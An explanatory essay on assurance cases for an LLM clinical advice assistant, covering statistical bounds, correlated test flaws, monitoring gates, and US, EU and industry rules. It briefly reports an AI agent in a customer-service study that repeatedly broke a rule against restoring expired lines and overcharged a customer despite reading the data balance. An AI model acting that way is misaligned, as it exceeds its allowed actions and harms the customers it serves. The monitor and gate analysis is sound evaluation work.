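The main claim must name the configuration, users and tasks it covers. "The assistant is safe" is too vague for any test to refute. The author divides the main claim into sub-claims, each narrow enough to support with a particular kind of evidence. If every sub-claim could be true while the main claim was false, a sub-claim is missing.

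The case also lists the assumptions it relies on without testing, such as that the hospital's guideline is medically sound. Finally, it lists the events that would void it because the old evidence would no longer count.

### A case for the hospital assistant

The main claim for the blood-thinner assistant, using invented figures, might be: "Version 3.1 is fit to advise ward doctors on which blood thinner to give adult patients, except in emergencies. Its advice matches the current guideline at least 98% of the time, its confidence figures are accurate, and a doctor can check any answer within a minute." The claim doesn't cover questions about doses, which are referred to a pharmacist.

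| Property | Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | At least 98% of answers match the guideline, and at most 0.3% could seriously harm a patient | Pharmacists mark answers to 1,000 questions sampled from real use | Future questions may differ from past ones |
| Calibrated | Answers given with 95% confidence are right at least 95% of the time, including for patients with poor kidney function | Stated confidence compared with results, group by group | The test contains too few errors and too few rare patients |
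| Checkable | Doctors can find the sources of an answer within a minute, and they notice most planted errors | An audit of citations and an experiment with ward doctors | Doctors may not check, and an omission leaves nothing to check |

The assistant has to score higher on the reliability test than the accuracy being claimed. If it gets 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong, its measured accuracy is exactly 98%, but its true error rate could be as high as 2.9%. To support a claim of 98% accuracy with 95% confidence, it can make at most 12 errors.

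Even then, doctors may start to ask harder questions once they trust the tool. In the Brussels hospital, the mix of questions changed noticeably between the pilot and routine use. The hospital can respond by marking a fresh random sample every month and having the software reject types of question that were not in the test. This works less well for unusual cases of a familiar type, which the software may not recognise as unusual.

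Calibration is harder to establish because a good assistant makes few errors to examine. Suppose it expressed low confidence in 10 of its 12 wrong answers. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, so the hospital can't tell how useful low confidence is as a warning. The hospital needs extra questions that are difficult enough to produce more errors, and must exclude those questions when it calculates the overall error rate.

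Small groups of patients cause a similar problem. If only 50 of the test questions concern patients with poor kidney function, even answering all of them correctly would not establish the sub-claim, because showing 95% accuracy with 95% confidence takes at least 59 right answers with no errors.

For the third sub-claim, an audit can show whether the citations support the advice, but not whether doctors will use them. This objection is serious because people in the experiments with users often accepted wrong advice that they could have checked. The hospital should therefore plant omissions as well as false statements in its own experiment. An assurance case is useful when a bad result forces a decision. Here, if the doctors miss most of the omissions, the hospital has to weaken the sub-claim or have a pharmacist review the answers.

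All three sub-claims could be true without patients being any healthier. At Penda Health, most of the alerts gave sound advice, but clinical officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of them. The main claim above is about the quality of advice, so a claim about patients' health would also need a field trial.

The case would become void if the provider changed the model, a new edition of the guideline came out, or the hospital opened the tool to another department. A single seriously harmful answer would not disprove a rate of 0.3%, which allows 60 such answers in 20,000. But the hospital should still suspend the type of answer concerned until it knows the cause, because the same fault could affect other patients.

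### What a clean test shows

Suppose the pharmacists find no seriously harmful answer among the 1,000. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability that n independent cases contain none is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

With 1,000 cases the result is 0.3%. If the assistant gave harmful answers at that rate, one in 20 tests of this size would still find none. The true rate may be far lower, but the test alone can't show that.

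| Cases tested, none harmful | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful answers this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

A hospital that called its tool safe because a test of 1,000 cases produced no harmful answers would be accepting up to 300 harmful answers in every 100,000. One harmful answer in the test would raise this upper limit from 0.3% to almost 0.5%. Doctors will catch some harmful answers, so fewer patients would be harmed.

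The calculation assumes that the cases represent real use and that the reviewers notice every harmful answer. If reviewers notice only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analyses 456 recorded runs in which an agent, a model that acts through tools, handled customer service for a phone company. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang counts only the tasks as independent, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

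### When several tests share one flaw

An assurance case often cites several tests that agree, and readers find this more convincing than a single result. How much more convincing it should be depends on whether the tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that the same pharmacist wrote the answer key for all three, and that there is a 5% chance that this pharmacist overlooked the guideline's exception for patients about to have surgery. An assistant that leaves out the exception would then pass every test. The chance that all three miss the fault becomes

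**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%**

This is about 50 times as high. A fourth test with the same key would barely reduce it, but a test with a key written by another hospital's pharmacists could reduce it a lot.

Huang found a clear case of this among the phone company's runs. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 of the 456 runs as failures. A program designed to give early warning of failure flagged 161 of those 231, when about 93 would be expected by chance. The two agreed because the program was trained on the benchmark's scores, so their agreement did not confirm that the scores were correct. In 30 runs, the agent broke a rule against restoring a phone line after its contract had ended. The benchmark scored most of these runs as successes, and the warning program flagged none of them.

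The same risk arises when a hospital uses one language model to judge another. In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) advise drug manufacturers to use such a judge only as a supplement, because two models can have overlapping weaknesses. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines.) According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, backup components in robots may likewise share software or a power supply with the parts they are meant to replace.

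Whoever writes an assurance case can look for shared flaws by asking which single mistake would let a faulty system pass every test. For the hospital assistant, the mistake might be an error in the answer key, an old sample of questions or a wrong entry in the patients' records. The next test should be one that this mistake would not affect, such as having a pharmacist examine some patients in person.

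Some calculations don't require independence. Suppose one test shows that at most 0.3% of answers contain a harmful statement, and another shows that at most 0.3% contain a harmful omission, each with 95% confidence. Then at most 0.6% of answers have either fault, with at least 90% confidence, even if the tests are related. Huang gives a proof of the general rule that the combined limit is the sum of the separate limits, and the chance that it is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances.

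### Proposals from 2026

Huang also proposes a ledger that records what a collection of evidence establishes. Each requirement counts as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed because no method in use could test it. The table shows how many of the phone company's 456 runs were found to have at least one problem as each method was added.

| Method added | What it checks | Runs flagged so far |
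|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Whether the run reached the required result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent followed 19 rules drawn from company documents | 391 |
| Support check | Whether certain actions and statements fitted what the agent had read | 401 |
| Early-warning program | Whether the run resembled known failures | 407 |

In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then charged for more data. The agent had broken none of the listed rules, and only the support check correctly flagged the run for its reasoning. The 49 unflagged runs may also contain faults that none of the methods could detect, so Huang does not count them as compliant.

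The ledger records the evidence for each configuration separately. The rule against restoring a line after its contract had ended applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. Huang then replayed the recorded actions through a gate, a program that blocks forbidden actions, and the gate rejected the violations in all 30 runs. This shows that a system with the gate meets the rule, provided that every action passes through the gate and the contract records are available, but the system without a gate still does not meet it.

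A gate of this kind could stop the hospital assistant from giving advice without a recent creatinine result. This would be stronger evidence than a test with no failures, because the software would enforce the rule in every case. But a gate can only block advice, not add to it, so it does little about omissions such as an exception the assistant left out. Huang's experiment also used simplified versions of the checking methods and an old model, and it tested the bookkeeping more than the accuracy of the checks.

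*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) concentrates on where to test. It separates the guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, the orchestration layer that handles prompts and retrieval, and the surrounding application. It matches tests to six kinds of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, changes in behaviour over time, and deliberate misuse.

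Testing by layer helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If the assistant recommends a dose, which is outside its permitted use, they can see whether the guardrail failed to recognise the question or the application displayed a blocked answer. Zhou counts out-of-scope advice as a failure even when it is correct. The six categories do not include poor calibration, so a team that followed them could leave calibration untested. The framework draws on earlier research and experience with one assistant for clinical research software, so it is best read as a checklist to adapt.

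Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for whole safety cases. They reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses. Many cases claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that the baseline was acceptable. Many did not state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates therefore require authors to state thresholds, standards for evidence and the changes that trigger a new assessment.

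An argument can follow a template and still be weak. Lee and colleagues give an example of reasoning by analogy in which someone infers that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it differs from an established one only in its interface. They warn that such analogies need careful justification. This one would be hard to justify, because the experiments with users showed that changing the display can alter how often people follow advice or check it.

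### Can an assurance case become paperwork?

Critics argue that organisations write these documents to obtain approval and then stop looking for danger. One study that Lee and colleagues reviewed makes the related point that safety cases should put reducing risk ahead of compliance. An argument in their catalogue illustrates the problem: a system follows the company's safety framework, no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk, and so the system is acceptable. The second premise assumes most of what the case is supposed to prove.

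The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Their work had become a box-ticking exercise and missed serious hazards. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with an assistant that has run for a year without a reported incident, particularly since few errors in such tools are reported.

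Defenders of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod's safety case failed because the people who wrote it had already decided the aircraft was safe, and that a written case at least lets others discover this. Lee and colleagues value assurance cases because writing one requires connecting concerns to explicit claims and evidence. Without a written case, the hospital would still be relying on assumptions that nobody could inspect.

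This reply is persuasive only if the case can fail. The hospital should set the pass mark before the test, ask someone outside the project to write the objections, and give a named person the authority to switch off the tool if a condition that voids the case occurs. Few of the 112 studies report monitoring, which suggests that many published cases would not meet this standard. There is also no good evidence yet that writing a case makes an LLM system safer. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their templates on a government system for evaluating tenders, which can show that the templates are usable but not that they prevent harm.

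A small hospital may not be able to afford the staff to mark 1,000 answers. It might do better to narrow its claim to a few common questions than to write a long document based on little evidence.

### The US test: can a clinician review the basis?

The US exemption for some decision support software dates from December 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, sets out the four criteria that software must meet to qualify. The table applies them to the blood-thinner assistant.

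| Criterion | Blood-thinner assistant |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Probably met, because it uses individual laboratory results |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as records and guidelines | Met |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Met if it lists options |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | Depends on the design and the time available |

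A tool that gives a single recommendation fails the third criterion. Under the January 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An assistant that tells a doctor to switch to one particular drug might therefore qualify only when the guideline allows no alternatives.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the data it needs, how developers built and validated it, and how well it worked in different groups. Each output should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The guidance gives the example of a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure. The tool identifies the guideline it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's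 criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

The blood-thinner assistant could meet most of these recommendations by showing the guideline edition, the date of the creatinine result and the rule that connects them. Describing the model's training data would be harder, because the integrator may not know what the provider used.

Under the 2026 guidance, urgency is no longer a reason to fail the third criterion, but Faruq and Deoras point out that it still counts under the fourth. For example, the FDA would be lenient towards a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems from ordinary medical information, but not towards one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

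The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, not whether clinicians actually review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test this with users, but does not require it in every case. The experiment with CORA suggested that showing sources is not enough to ensure proper review.

Exempt software also avoids the FDA's review of medical devices, so the agency does not check its accuracy before hospitals use it. The exemption is reasonable only if clinicians can catch the software's errors themselves, because it relies on their review in place of the FDA's.

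### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use them.

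The article does not set a minimum score. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. This flexibility makes sense, because a 2% error rate might be tolerable for finding a leaflet but not for choosing a drug. However, it also lets a provider declare a high score on an easy test. A hospital should therefore ask which questions the declared figure covers, and whether the test used the same prompts and documents as the product it is buying.

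Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats transparency and human oversight as controls that should be proportionate to the risk. Both duties are broader than the US test because they apply even when clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. But making people aware of automation bias may achieve little, because the evidence that training helps is weak.

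A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III includes tools that help authorities judge who is eligible for public benefits and tools that help courts research the law. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital assistant if it counted as a high-risk device. Until then, hospitals can't rely on the Act to make a supplier declare a system's accuracy, but they can ask for this information in a contract.

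### Industry guides

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group that develops voluntary guidance for health organisations. Its guide to clinical decision support covers almost the same kind of tool as the worked example, an LLM that retrieves medical material and answers a clinician's question, with references shown beside the answer. A working group developed the guide during 2025, according to CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups*.

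The guide is more practical than the laws because it recommends specific measurements. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* groups them under usefulness, fairness, safety and reliability, and transparency. One measurement is the time a user takes to complete a set task with the tool. A hospital should interpret this time alongside the number of errors users catch, since a doctor who never opens the references will finish sooner.

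Drug manufacturers face stricter rules. A draft annex to the EU's manufacturing guide, Annex 22, would allow only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. PharmTech (2026) quotes the draft as explicitly excluding LLMs from critical applications. In February 2026, companies asked for permission to use LLMs in critical work under a strong risk-based framework, according to meeting notes from the EU's medicines regulator (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion and had arranged a workshop for the end of June.

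The draft's requirement would make decisions reproducible but not necessarily right. The companies' case depends on whether other controls can make up for the model's weaknesses.

Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose seven layers of such controls. Software checks the input, retrieval supplies approved documents, and the company chooses a suitable model and may train it further on its own examples. More software checks the output and can hold back answers with low confidence. Staff monitor the system in use, doubtful cases can be passed to a person, and an audit trail records how the system reached each result. Companies choose the layers according to the risk, so a low-risk tool may not need all seven.

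These layers were designed for systems that make decisions automatically, but most would also suit decision support. The article sets one clear standard, that the new system should miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces. A hospital could adopt the same rule by comparing the errors doctors make with and without the assistant. The article does not specify how strict each check should be. Layers that rely on the same documents or similar models may also fail together.

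### Which properties the rules cover

| | Reliable | Calibrated | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Describe validation results; no minimum accuracy | Not required, though outputs should show missing data | The central requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, declared and maintained | Not named in the accuracy duty | Users must be able to interpret and override outputs |
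| CHAI guide | A main heading | Not a main heading | References appear beside answers |
| Seven control layers | Checks on inputs and outputs, and monitoring | Confidence thresholds, but no set test of their accuracy | Audit trail and explanations, depending on risk |

Calibration receives the least attention, although a busy doctor needs to know which answers to check first. The pharmaceutical layers come closest to addressing it, but a confidence threshold is of little use if the confidence figures are inaccurate. A hospital can fill this gap through its contract. For each new version, it could require the supplier to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on the hospital's own questions, and to report the results separately for patients with poor kidney function and other high-risk groups.
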